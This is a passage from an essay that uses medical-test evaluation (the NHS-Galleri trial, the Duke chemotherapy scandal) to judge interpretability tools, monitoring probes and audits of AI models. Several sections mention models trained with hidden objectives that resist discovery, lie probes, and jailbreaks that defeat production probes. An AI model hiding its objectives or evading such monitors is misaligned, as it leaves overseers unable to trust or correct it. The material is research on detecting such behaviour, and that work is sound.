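|---|---|---|
| Ablate A alone | Behaviour stops | No change |
| Disrupt both, then restore A alone | No change | Behaviour returns |

Ablating components one at a time would miss a pair when either component is enough to produce the behaviour, and restoring them one at a time would miss a pair when the behaviour needs both. Even if patching a component from a normal run into a disrupted one restores the behaviour, this shows only that the component is sufficient while the rest of the network is working. Patching from a disrupted run into a normal one tests whether the component is necessary.

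Steering tests whether adding a direction can produce a behaviour. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent passed this test, but the model might still be able to answer ordinary questions about the bridge without it.

### How an edit can mislead

Researchers can ablate a component in several ways, each of which gives the rest of the network different inputs. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts, and resampling replaces it with its value from another prompt. Suppose an activation is usually between 4 and 6, with a mean of 5. Setting it to zero removes the information it carries but also gives later layers an input outside the range they were trained on, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Mean ablation keeps the activation in its usual range, but its combination with other activations may still be unusual.

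Ablation can also miss a component that contributes to a behaviour, because backup pathways can compensate for its loss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this the "hydra effect". It could explain why GPT-2 small still completed nearly all sentences correctly after Munigety ablated 15 name latents. Ablating components in groups can expose a backup, but researchers have to guess which components belong in the group.

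Patching a single direction instead of a whole component can cause a more surprising error, which Makelov and colleagues described in 2023 as an interpretability illusion. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b. On ordinary prompts, a is 1 for French text and −1 for German text, while b is always 0. Later layers respond to b but not to a.

Patching the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a French prompt, with activations (1, 0), into a German prompt, with activations (−1, 0), replaces only the part of the German activations that lies along the diagonal. The result is (0, 1). The edit has switched on b, which changes the output even though b carries no information about the language. That information is in a, which doesn't affect the output. The patch therefore makes it look as if the network had been using the diagonal to represent French. Patching a alone or b alone leaves the output unchanged,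 which shows that this appearance is misleading.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. The check is still needed, because a direction may work only by activating a pathway that is inactive on ordinary prompts. Such a direction may be useful for steering, but it does not explain the model's ordinary behaviour.

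### Why activations do not fix the effect of an edit

In many searches, researchers select latents by how their activity varies with a behaviour, then steer with them or ablate them. Guo and colleagues show that ablating a highly ranked latent can have little effect. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Of the 39 latents that a statistical search selected for this task, ablating the top-ranked one barely changed that probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403 with an edit only a quarter of the size. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

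Running prompts through a network shows only how it responds to the activations those prompts produce. Suppose two activations, x₁ and x₂, are equal on every prompt. A network that outputs x₁ then gives the same answers as one that outputs x₂, and every correlation and probe coefficient is the same for both. But adding 1 to x₁ alone changes the first network's output by 1 and doesn't affect the second's.

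Guo and colleagues prove a general version. Let F(x) be the model's output for activations x, let x₀ be the activations on one prompt, and let ζ be a vector at right angles to every difference between the activations on different prompts. Define another function,

G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₀).

The added term is zero on every prompt, so F and G fit the data equally well. But if an edit u moves the activations in a direction that the prompts don't cover, its effect under G differs from its effect under F by ζ · u. This difference can be any number, positive or negative, depending on the choice of ζ, so the data don't determine even the sign of the effect. The result applies to anything calculated from activations and outputs alone, including knockoff selection.

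How much this matters depends on how many directions the prompts cover. Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most 11, which cover at most ten of the hundreds or thousands of directions, so nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the covered directions. Larger groups would cover more. The proof also applies to someone who sees only the activations and outputs. A researcher with access to the network can calculate its gradient, which directly gives the local effect of an edit.

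### The three-term gap

Guo and colleagues use the gradient to define an edit's attribution,

α = average of Δ(x) · ∇F(x),

where Δ(x) is the change that the edit makes on a prompt and ∇F(x) is how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. They compare α with ρ, the change that a linear probe would predict for the same edit, and prove that

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance.

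The Stein residual arises when the output isn't a linear function of a feature's strength. Suppose a latent has strength 0 on half of the prompts and 1 on the other half, and the output is the cube of that strength. A line fitted to the data has a slope of 1, but the local slopes at the two points are 0 and 3, with a mean of 1.5, so the probe would underestimate the average effect of a small increase.

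The omitted-variable term arises when the probe reads something that usually changes with the activation the network uses. In the example with x₁ and x₂, a probe on x₁ predicts that adding 1 to x₁ will change the output by 1. If the network uses x₂, the true change is 0. The same term covers edits at tokens the probe doesn't read. A probe on the last token of a prompt predicts no effect from ablating a latent that is active only on earlier tokens.

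The edit-gradient covariance matters mainly for ablation, because ablating a latent makes a larger change where the latent is more active. Suppose a latent has strength 2 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, and the output changes by 1 per unit of the latent where it is active and not at all elsewhere. Ablation lowers the output by 2 on half of the prompts, or by 1 on average. Multiplying the average edit (−1) by the average sensitivity (0.5) leaves out the covariance and gives a fall of only 0.5. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, so the covariance is zero.

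### Four models and their autoencoders

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in four models, with one SAE per model, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. The table covers the latents selected by their statistical search. For ablations that had any effect, the last two columns show how often each method correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the probability of the right answer.

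| Model | Latent-task pairs | Median attribution, as a share of the probe coefficient | Correct signs, gradient | Correct signs, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probes were a poor guide to the effect of an ablation. Their scores of 17–35% are below the 50% expected from a coin toss, but they don't show that the probes reliably predicted the opposite of what happened, because a prediction of exactly zero counted as wrong. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the pairs had a real attribution but a probe prediction of zero or nearly zero, mostly because the latent was never active on the final token.

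The gradient also predicted the effect of small steering edits almost perfectly, as expected, because the gradient is by definition the effect of a very small edit. Larger edits are a better test. When the researchers steered each latent by its maximum observed activity, the gradient still gave the right sign for nearly all pairs. At five times that strength, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size for most pairs. A developer who plans to steer strongly therefore has to measure the effect at the planned strength.

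The choice of method also changed which latents looked best. Attribution gave its top rank to the latent with the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 comparisons, each covering one model and one task. The original search's statistic did so in three, and the probe coefficient in one. In every model and task, sets of up to ten latents chosen by attribution had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. They did better on average than sets chosen by the original statistical search in three of the four models.

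These results support using statistical searches to find candidate latents and gradients to choose among them. The gradient step takes only one backward pass through the network per prompt. However, the results come from one layer of each model, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether any latent is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, since attribution measures only the effect of a particular edit.

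### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a complete set of ablations may not single out one explanation. If either component A or component B is enough to produce a behaviour, each is a working circuit on its own. Researchers often require a circuit to be minimal, meaning that removing any part of it impairs the behaviour. Both circuits meet this requirement, although they share no components.

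*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and regards it as the main weakness of causal methods. Probes and SAEs suffer more from underspecification, where many possible models fit the data. Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing only simpler explanations, but they need more targeted interventions to deal with overdetermination.

A dispute over small networks shows how hard it can be to settle on one explanation of how a network works. Researchers trained the networks to take two permutations, or reorderings, of five objects and output the single permutation that results from performing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), concluded that the networks turn each permutation into a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), concluded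 that they use cosets, which are sets such as "all permutations that move object 1 to position 4".

Both methods would give the right answer. If one permutation moves object 1 to position 2, and the next moves whatever is in position 2 to position 4, together they move object 1 to position 4. A network can find the whole answer by tracking enough facts of this kind.

The two descriptions also overlap. A five-by-five matrix of zeros and ones can represent a permutation of five objects, with a 1 in column 1, row 4 exactly when object 1 moves to position 4. That entry also shows whether the permutation belongs to the coset, so activations that correlate with one description can also correlate with the other.

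Both papers passed peer review. Lan and colleagues report that a third paper, by Wilson Wu and colleagues, later brought the two accounts into one framework and found each partly correct. The original results couldn't be compared because the experiments used different methods. Lan and colleagues conclude that the field needs shared standards for auditing. The case also shows that two competing accounts don't prove that a question has no answer, because a more complete explanation can sometimes reconcile them.

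### Tests on known mechanisms

Researchers can test their methods on networks whose mechanism they already know. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten small networks built to carry out specified computations, and four tasks in pretrained language models with previously published circuits.

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness. They replace all the signals from outside the circuit, run the network, and measure how close its output probabilities are to those of the intact network. Geng and colleagues asked whether the more faithful of two equally large circuits is also better at reproducing the intact network's answers on new prompts. (For one task, which involves comparing years, they counted correct answers instead.)

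The worse circuit often got the better faithfulness score. The researchers ran four popular search methods on the pretrained models and compared the circuits each method found. With signals resampled from other prompts, the worse circuit scored better in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Across all four methods, the share was 18.0% with resampling, 27.6% with mean ablation and 41.2% with zero ablation. Two other ways of scoring faithfulness had similar problems.

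Many of these mistakes were small. With resampling, the preferred circuit was worse by an average of one or two percentage points, and each test used only 100 prompts, so some of the mistakes may be due to chance. Others were too large to be explained by chance. In one of the networks with a known mechanism, zero ablation gave most of the altered circuits a better score than the true one, even though those circuits reproduced the network's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

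Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replaced signals, which change the circuit's operating conditions. They selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases, a restoration made the score rank the better circuit higher, both on the prompts used to find the restoration and on new ones. This supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 restorations per case. The result would be stronger with a control showing how rarely the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. Their measure of which circuit is better also relies on resampled signals, so it may share some of the same distortion.

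Agreement with a network's answers also cannot identify the true circuit. In one network with a known mechanism, the true circuit reproduced 97.8% of the answers, while one search method found 30 different circuits of the same size that reproduced 100% on average. The same method reached 100% in seven of the ten networks, with at least 25 different circuits in each, although these circuits may share most of their connections.

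### Is it enough to predict and control?

One pragmatic response, taken in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, is to give up the search for a single true mechanism. The paper treats an explanation as a simplified model for answering a stated set of questions about a network, including what would happen after an edit. If two circuits work equally well for answering all those questions, either is an acceptable explanation.

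Buyse and colleagues note that a surrogate with strong trial-level evidence is useful for predicting the results of new trials even if it does not lie on the causal path from treatment to survival. Regulators can approve a drug based on such a prediction without fully understanding the biology.

How good the answer is depends on which questions are included. Suppose that either A or B can produce a harmful behaviour. A circuit containing only A may predict the behaviour perfectly on ordinary prompts, but if a developer deletes A, the behaviour will continue because B can still produce it. That developer also needs to test what happens after the deletion.

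Predictions can also fail when the interventions change. In advanced colorectal cancer, researchers used the time until a tumour grows as a surrogate for survival. Across ten trials of older drugs, the effect on the surrogate explained 98% of the variation in the effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained only 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments after the tumour had grown could weaken the link. Likewise, even if steering a latent reliably controls a behaviour, a developer needs new evidence before using that latent as a training target, because training can change parts of the network that steering does not change.

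## When is an accurate probe or feature worth using?

The markers that Diamandis called true but not useful were accurate, but acting on them did little for patients. Researchers can measure a marker's accuracy in a single group of people, but to measure its utility they need a comparison group that goes without the test.

### The NHS-Galleri trial

A large trial in England recently made this comparison for Galleri, a blood test from GRAIL. Tumours shed DNA fragments into the blood, and Galleri uses chemical marks on those fragments to look for signs of cancer and predict which organ it is in.

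*Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a randomised trial of 142,250 people aged 50–77. Half were assigned to have their blood samples tested and half to have them stored. The researchers took samples at the start and again one and two years later, and about 88% of participants gave the third sample. Everyone kept their usual NHS care, and only people with a positive result learned which group they were in.

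Galleri's accuracy held up. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,801 positive results over the three rounds, of which 937 (52%) led to a cancer diagnosis. Specificity was 99.55%, and sensitivity was 30.7% for all cancers diagnosed within a year of the blood sample. Nitzan Rosenfeld of the Barts Cancer Institute compares the 52% with ordinary urgent referrals for suspected cancer in England, about 6% of which end in a diagnosis (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to press release from Grail on full results*).

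The primary endpoint was closer to a measure of utility. It was the rate of stage III and IV diagnoses for 12 types of cancer that cause most cancer deaths. If screening catches cancers early enough to matter, fewer people should reach these late stages. The designers had projected a fall of about 20%, but 706 people in the tested group and 688 in the control group had a late-stage diagnosis (rate ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.92–1.14). That interval is hard to reconcile with a true reduction of 20% over this period.

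The table gives the rate in the tested group divided by the rate in the control group, for the same 12 cancers.

| Screening round | Stages III and IV | Stage IV only |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.19 (0.98–1.43) | 0.91 (0.71–1.18) |
| Second | 0.95 (0.77–1.17) | 0.78 (0.57–1.06) |
| Third | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) | 0.74 (0.57–0.95) |
| All three | 1.03 (0.92–1.14) | 0.86 (0.74–1.00) |

The tested group had 53 fewer stage IV cancers than the control group but 73 more at stage III. Even if all 53 had been found at stage III instead, 20 of the extra stage III cancers would remain unexplained. Sasieni and colleagues suggest that the test found some cancers before they caused symptoms, in which case doctors will diagnose the equivalent cancers in the control group later. Some of the extra diagnoses may also be cancers that would never have caused harm, and the trial's results so far don't distinguish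 between these explanations.

### The dispute over stage IV

GRAIL (2026), which paid for the trial, announced the results under a headline about a "substantial reduction" in stage IV diagnoses and called the stage IV results "nominally statistically significant". The upper end of the overall interval was 0.998, just below 1, which would mean no difference.

But the researchers had agreed beforehand to test their hypotheses in a fixed order and stop at the first failure, another way to limit false findings from multiple tests. The first test, on late-stage diagnoses of the 12 cancers, failed. Sasieni and colleagues therefore treat all the secondary results as descriptive and warn readers not to use the intervals to test hypotheses. The trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Does screening with the Galleri test in the NHS reduce the likelihood* (2021), lists 17 secondary outcomes, so it wouldn't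 be surprising if one or two came close to significance by luck. The registration didn't list stage IV separately until an edit in April 2026. The trial's papers describe it as prespecified, and a registration is often less detailed than the full protocol, so the edit alone doesn't show that anyone changed the plan.

Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research told the Science Media Centre that chance could still explain some of the secondary results and that the press release misrepresented the trial by leading with one of them. Rosenfeld was more encouraged because the ratios improved from round to round. The first round detects a backlog of undiagnosed cancers, so later rounds better indicate how a long-running programme would perform. Rosenfeld also warned that reinterpreting a trial after seeing the results risks "moving the goal posts".

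The trend is weaker evidence than it looks for stages III and IV combined. A late-stage cancer found in the first round can't be a new diagnosis in the third, so part of the later improvement may offset the excess in the first round. This applies less to stage IV alone, where the tested group already had a slightly lower rate in the first round. The stage IV result is a good reason to keep following the participants. According to the trial's website, NHS-Galleri, the researchers will examine the results again with another 12 months of data.

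Late-stage diagnosis is a surrogate endpoint for death from cancer. Rosenfeld estimates that a trial with deaths as its endpoint would take nearly 20 years, by which time the test would probably be obsolete. The researchers plan to compare cancer deaths three and six years after the last visit, but they did not design the trial to be large enough to detect a difference.

Experts read the same evidence differently. In September 2026 an advisory panel to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 10–0 that the Galleri cancer test is safe, 6–4 that it is effective, and 7–2 with one abstention that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026). Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*, reports that a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial that month gave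 "an unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test was ready for population-wide screening. The Cancer Letter's *Letai* (2026) reports that Anthony Letai, the director of the National Cancer Institute, also said the data did not support widespread use. The panel's votes and the editorial do not fully conflict, because the panel was considering a test that individual doctors would order for adults aged 50 and over, while the editorial was about offering it to a whole population.

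### What share of the flags are right?

Galleri's positive predictive value (PPV) of 52% depends on how common cancer is among the people tested as well as on the test. A test flags a true case with a probability equal to its sensitivity, and it wrongly flags a non-case with a probability of 1 − specificity. Weighting each by how common it is gives

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

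Suppose a probe checks a model's replies for a harmful behaviour, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%. The table shows the expected results for a million replies.

| Base rate | Harmful replies | Caught | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 400,000 | 2,500 | 99.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,950 | 62% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 4,995 | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 8 | 5,000 | 0.16% |

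The first row resembles many test sets, in which half of the examples are positive. The last row may be closer to what a developer would face when monitoring for something like deliberate sabotage. The probe is equally accurate in every row, but in the last row a reviewer would read about 625 harmless replies for each harmful one.

Better sensitivity hardly helps when the behaviour is this rare. A probe that caught all ten harmful replies would raise the PPV only from 0.16% to 0.20%. For half of the flags to be correct, the probe could raise only about eight false alarms in a million replies, a specificity of 99.9992%. After Cooney and colleagues corrected its threshold, the Apollo lie probe had a sensitivity of 73.2% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, about 7% of the probe's flags would be correct.

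A second check on the flagged replies can raise the PPV substantially. Suppose it has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first probe, and its errors are independent of the first probe's. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, ten million replies include 100 harmful ones. The first probe catches 80 of these and raises 50,000 false alarms. The second check flags 64 of the 80 and only 250 of the false alarms, so the PPV rises to 20%. Two probes trained on the same data would probably do much worse, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

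The formula also needs a sensitivity and specificity measured in the population being tested. Galleri's PPV fell from 58.0% in the first round to 45.8% in the third, mainly because its sensitivity fell from 37.2% to 26.7%. The share of participants with cancer barely changed (1.60% against 1.54%). Sensitivity may have fallen because the first round had already removed many of the cancers that were easiest to detect. Neal and colleagues found that testing detected cancer about four times as often in people in their seventies as in people in their fifties, but false positives were also about four times as common (0.76% against 0.18%). The PPV was therefore similar in the two groups, which could not have been predicted from the base rates and the overall specificity.

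The same could happen to a probe for cyberattacks. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary conversations would probably underestimate the rate among security professionals, whose legitimate requests look much more like attacks.

### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

Whether a PPV of 14% is good enough depends on how much a false alarm costs compared with a missed case. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a measure called net benefit that takes these costs into account. It starts from the lowest probability of disease, p, at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% chance of cancer is willing to do nine needless biopsies to find one cancer, so each needless biopsy counts as one ninth of a cancer found. In general, for N people tested,

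net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p).

Testing nobody has a net benefit of zero, and a test with a negative value does more harm than good.

Suppose a developer can choose between two probes. Probe A has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%, and probe B has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. In a million replies, 1,000 of them harmful, A catches 800 harmful replies and raises 4,995 false alarms, while B catches 950 and raises 19,980. The table shows each probe's net benefit multiplied by a million, so one unit equals one harmful reply caught.

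| False alarms the developer would accept per catch | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −199 | −3,046 |
| 50 | 700 | 550 |
| 500 | 790 | 910 |

If a false alarm is expensive, the developer should use neither probe. Probe A is better when the cost of a false alarm is moderate, and probe B is better when it is low. AUROC isn't enough to choose between these options because it averages over all thresholds and doesn't include costs. Under Munigety's assumed costs of $50 for a missed error and $0.42 for a false alarm, catching one error is worth about 119 false alarms.

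Net benefit still assumes that catching a true case does some good. Galleri found 937 cancers and produced 864 false positives, less than one needless work-up per cancer. Even a fairly cautious doctor would consider it worthwhile by this measure, yet late-stage diagnoses did not fall. A probe could likewise catch true cases without doing any good if reviewers see its flags only after the harm is done or have too many to read.

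### Does the probe beat what already exists?

A new marker must also improve on the tests doctors already have. B7-H4 failed to improve on CA125. The equivalent question for an SAE latent is whether it does a job better than a plain probe, a prompt or fine-tuning.

In early 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs improve classification on 113 datasets. They focused on conditions where SAEs might help: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Probes built on SAE latents sometimes beat standard classifiers on individual datasets. But a researcher doesn't know in advance which method will work best, so the team also compared a toolkit of standard classifiers with one that added SAE probes, using validation data to pick a method from each. Adding the SAE probes brought no consistent improvement. This comparison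 is a good test of added value because it measures what a researcher would lose without the SAE.

AxBench, a benchmark from Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues from around the same time, covers both steering and detection in two Gemma 2 models. Prompting was the best way to make a model bring up a given concept, followed by fine-tuning. One of the best methods for detecting a concept was also one of the simplest. It takes the average activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the difference as a direction. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

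Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025. It trained probes to recognise harmful requests and tested them on attacks unlike those in the training data. Plain linear probes did better on these attacks than probes built on SAE latents, and the team decided to prioritise SAE research less.

Dana Arad and colleagues partly answered these results in 2025, arguing that many steering experiments had used the wrong latents. The latents that respond to a concept in the input are rarely the ones that affect what the model writes. When the researchers discarded latents with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. This fits the finding by Guo and colleagues that gradients identify influential latents better than correlations do. The improvement weakens AxBench's case against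 steering with SAEs, but not the results on classification.

Kenny Peng and colleagues drew a different distinction in the same year, between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. In all three negative results, the researchers already knew what to look for and had labels for it, which gives a supervised probe an obvious advantage. An SAE might still point researchers to something nobody had thought to label, as Goodfire's SAE did with DNA fragment length, which the company then measured without the SAE. For that use, an SAE should be compared with other ways of generating hypotheses, such as asking a language model to read the examples.

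### Probes in production

Plain probes have a better practical record than SAEs, mostly because they are cheap to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model read every prompt instead could double the cost of running the service if that model is as capable as the first. A probe is cheaper because it uses activations that the first model has already computed.

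The team compared its probes, which read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with prompted versions of three Gemini models. The best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and better than the smaller Flash Lite, at less than a ten-thousandth of the language models' cost. The team scored each method by a weighted average of its false-positive and false-negative rates, with the most weight on false alarms from ordinary harmless traffic, and chose each threshold to minimise this average on separate validation data. The weights play the same role as the exchange rate in net benefit.

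Combining the probe with Flash worked better than using either alone. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if it is above an upper one, and sends only the prompts in between to Flash. One version had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Another sent 8% of the prompts to Flash and had a lower error than any single method, though Kramár and colleagues note that the error bars are wide.

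Long prompts caused the most trouble. If a probe averages its scores over all tokens, 20 suspicious tokens make up a fifth of a 100-token prompt but only 0.2% of a 10,000-token prompt. The team's new designs take the highest score from any single token or short window, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt doesn't lower the result. This let the team train on short prompts, which costs less than a tenth as much as training on long ones. The new probes still had difficulty with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and with conversations of several turns, and they did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

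Google has put probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini. This suggests the company considers them worth using, but it doesn't show how many attacks they have prevented. The weighted error doesn't give the positive predictive value, which depends on how rare attacks are among real users.

Anthropic has used linear probes in a similar way, as part of a system that Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues described in early 2026. Lightweight classifiers screen every conversation and pass suspicious ones to classifiers that need more computing power. The system needed a fortieth of the computing power of the team's baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 conversations per million. If one conversation in 100,000 were a real attack, at most ten of those 500 refusals could be correct, so the PPV would be at most 2%. The system could still have a positive net benefit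 if a successful attack would be very serious and a mistaken refusal would only annoy the user.

### Trials with and without the tool

In a randomised trial of a probe, a company could assign half of its accounts to the existing safeguards and half to the same safeguards plus the probe, then compare confirmed misuse, complaints about refusals and reviewer hours. It would need to find misuse in both groups without using the probe. Otherwise, the group with the probe would appear to have more misuse simply because the probe detects it. Galleri's researchers solved the same problem by taking diagnoses for both groups from the national cancer registry.

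A trial of an interpretability tool for auditing could be smaller. Researchers would prepare some models with a hidden behaviour and some without, then randomly assign auditors to work with or without the tool for the same number of hours. The main outcomes would be the share of hidden behaviours the auditors found and the number they reported in models that had none. If the tool raised the share found from 40% to 60%, the trial would need about 95 independent audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

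Researchers have run parts of such a trial in what they call auditing games. In the best-known example, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in 2025 to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. This shows that an audit can find a hidden objective, but it is weak evidence about the value of interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Four teams are also too few for a reliable comparison.

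*AuditBench* (2026) replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which makes many more audits practical. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Each behaviour was instilled by two training methods and at two levels of further training to resist discovery. The agent questions a model over several turns with a chosen set of tools, then guesses the behaviour. The rest of the set-up stays the same, so differences in the agent's success rate measure what each tool adds. Tools that only prompt the model helped the agent most, although interpretability tools were sometimes useful. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did not make the agent more successful when it had to decide how to use them, so a tool's accuracy did not guarantee its utility.

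Researchers can run an agent twice on the same model, with and without a tool, because unlike a human participant it will not remember the first attempt. But the 56 models contain only 14 behaviours, so they provide fewer than 56 independent tests. A tool that helps an AI agent may also help a human auditor more, less or not at all.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison, measuring how much better an agent's predictions are with each tool than without it. The paper warns that results from auditing games can vary considerably with how researchers implanted the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over to naturally arising behaviours. Success in finding planted behaviours is therefore a surrogate endpoint too. To validate it, researchers would need to show that the tools that do best in these games also find more problems that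 nobody planted. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned human auditors to work with or without an interpretability tool and then measured the effect on a deployed model.

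## What should be fixed in advance, reported and checked?

A trial shows whether a test is worth using only if the researchers know exactly which test they tried. In 2007, doctors at Duke University began using gene-expression tests to help choose chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials. The developers had not fixed the tests' computations before evaluating them. The tests turned out to be invalid, and the case led the US Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, to set out what researchers should settle before they validate a test.

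### The Duke chemotherapy tests

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke published a method for predicting which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. They used a public panel of 60 cancer cell lines with known responses to common drugs. For each drug, they found the genes whose activity differed most between the most sensitive and most resistant cell lines, then built a model that used those genes to classify a patient's tumour. They reported success on independent patients, and a 2007 follow-up study suggested that the predictions could have raised response rates among certain breast cancer patients from 44% to 70%.

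Doctors at MD Anderson Cancer Center wanted to use the method, so they asked two of the statisticians who had examined the ovarian cancer blood test to look into it. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, describe having to reconstruct the Duke team's analysis from the posted data. Most of the errors they found were simple. The team had tested its predictor for the drug doxorubicin on 122 leukaemia samples, reportedly 23 sensitive and 99 resistant. The study that supplied the samples had found 94 sensitive and 28 resistant, which suggested that someone had reversed the labels. A predictor that seemed accurate on reversed labels would tend to recommend the drug to patients it could not help. In data the team posted later, only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct. One sample appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times.

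The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) describes another problem with the cisplatin predictor: its published gene list was off by one row, so it named the wrong genes. After Baggerly and Coombes corrected the shift, four genes remained unexplained. The Duke team had cited those four as evidence that the predictor made biological sense. A plausible label for a latent offers no more protection against error than that plausible story about the genes did.

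Duke opened two lung cancer trials in 2007 and a breast cancer trial in 2008, which together had enrolled 127 patients by July 2010. The cisplatin test guided lung cancer treatment, although the team had reported no validation of it on lung tumours. The only published validation of the test for another drug, pemetrexed, used 17 cell lines. In a March 2008 grant application, Potti called it "a little bit premature" to use the pemetrexed test to sort patients, but one of the trials had opened in October 2007 to do so.

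In November 2009 the National Cancer Institute (NCI) asked for the data and code behind a different Duke test, a lung cancer score that was part of another trial. With these, NCI found the model unstable and could not reproduce results from the trial's approval two years earlier. Duke had suspended its own three trials the month before. It restarted them in February 2010, suspended them again in July and later closed them permanently.

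The Office of Research Integrity's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) concluded that Potti had altered data to make the predictors look more accurate. He had reversed the recorded response of 24 of 133 patients in one dataset and switched whether the cancer came back for 46 of 89 samples in another. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings. Retraction Watch's *It's official* (2015) reports more than ten retractions. Duke surveyed 162 investigators on 40 of Potti's papers and found that none had asked questions or called for a retraction until Duke contacted them.

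### Locking the procedure

The Institute of Medicine committee asked how a sound process would have worked, not who was at fault. Its central rule is that at the end of the discovery phase, researchers should write down every computational step from the raw measurement to the result, including the threshold, and stop changing them. The Duke team had used different thresholds for breast and ovarian tumours, so the two validations could not have tested the same locked procedure.

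A threshold chosen after seeing the outcomes can hide a failure. Suppose a predictor's scores average 0 in patients who do not respond to a drug and 2 in patients who do, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A threshold of 1 classifies 84% of each group correctly. At a second hospital, a different instrument adds 1 to every score, so a threshold of 1 correctly classifies 98% of responders but only 50% of non-responders. If the researchers look at the outcomes and move the threshold to 2, they can report 84% again. But a doctor at a third hospital, with no outcomes to look at, would not know which threshold to use. Probe scores can shift between datasets in the same way.

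The Institute of Medicine also recommends that researchers confirm the locked procedure on independent samples, ideally making their predictions before they know the outcomes. They should release the data and code, and define the test precisely, including its intended use. Once a trial has begun, they should change the test only by formally amending the protocol, and a substantial change may require restarting the study. If no independent samples are available during discovery, the committee allows a candidate test to move on to laboratory validation without this confirmation, though with a higher risk of failing there.

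Locking the predictor would not by itself have exposed the altered data at Duke, because a locked predictor can still pass if somebody switches the outcomes to match its predictions. To prevent that, someone outside the team has to hold the outcomes until the predictions are in. Access to data and code also matters, because it let NCI and the MD Anderson statisticians find errors that the published articles did not reveal.

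### REMARK, STARD and qualification

Two widely used guidelines set out what authors should report. REMARK, published in 2005, covers studies of markers that predict how a cancer will develop. Authors should describe the patients and their treatment, explain how they handled and measured the specimens, and state how they chose any cut-off. They should also report how much the marker adds to standard predictors such as tumour stage. STARD, published in 2003 and revised in 2015, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. Authors should state how they recruited participants, whether they chose the threshold in advance, and whether the people reading the test knew the diagnosis. They should also give the number of participants with each combination of test result and diagnosis. A badly designed study can comply with either guideline if its authors describe it fully.

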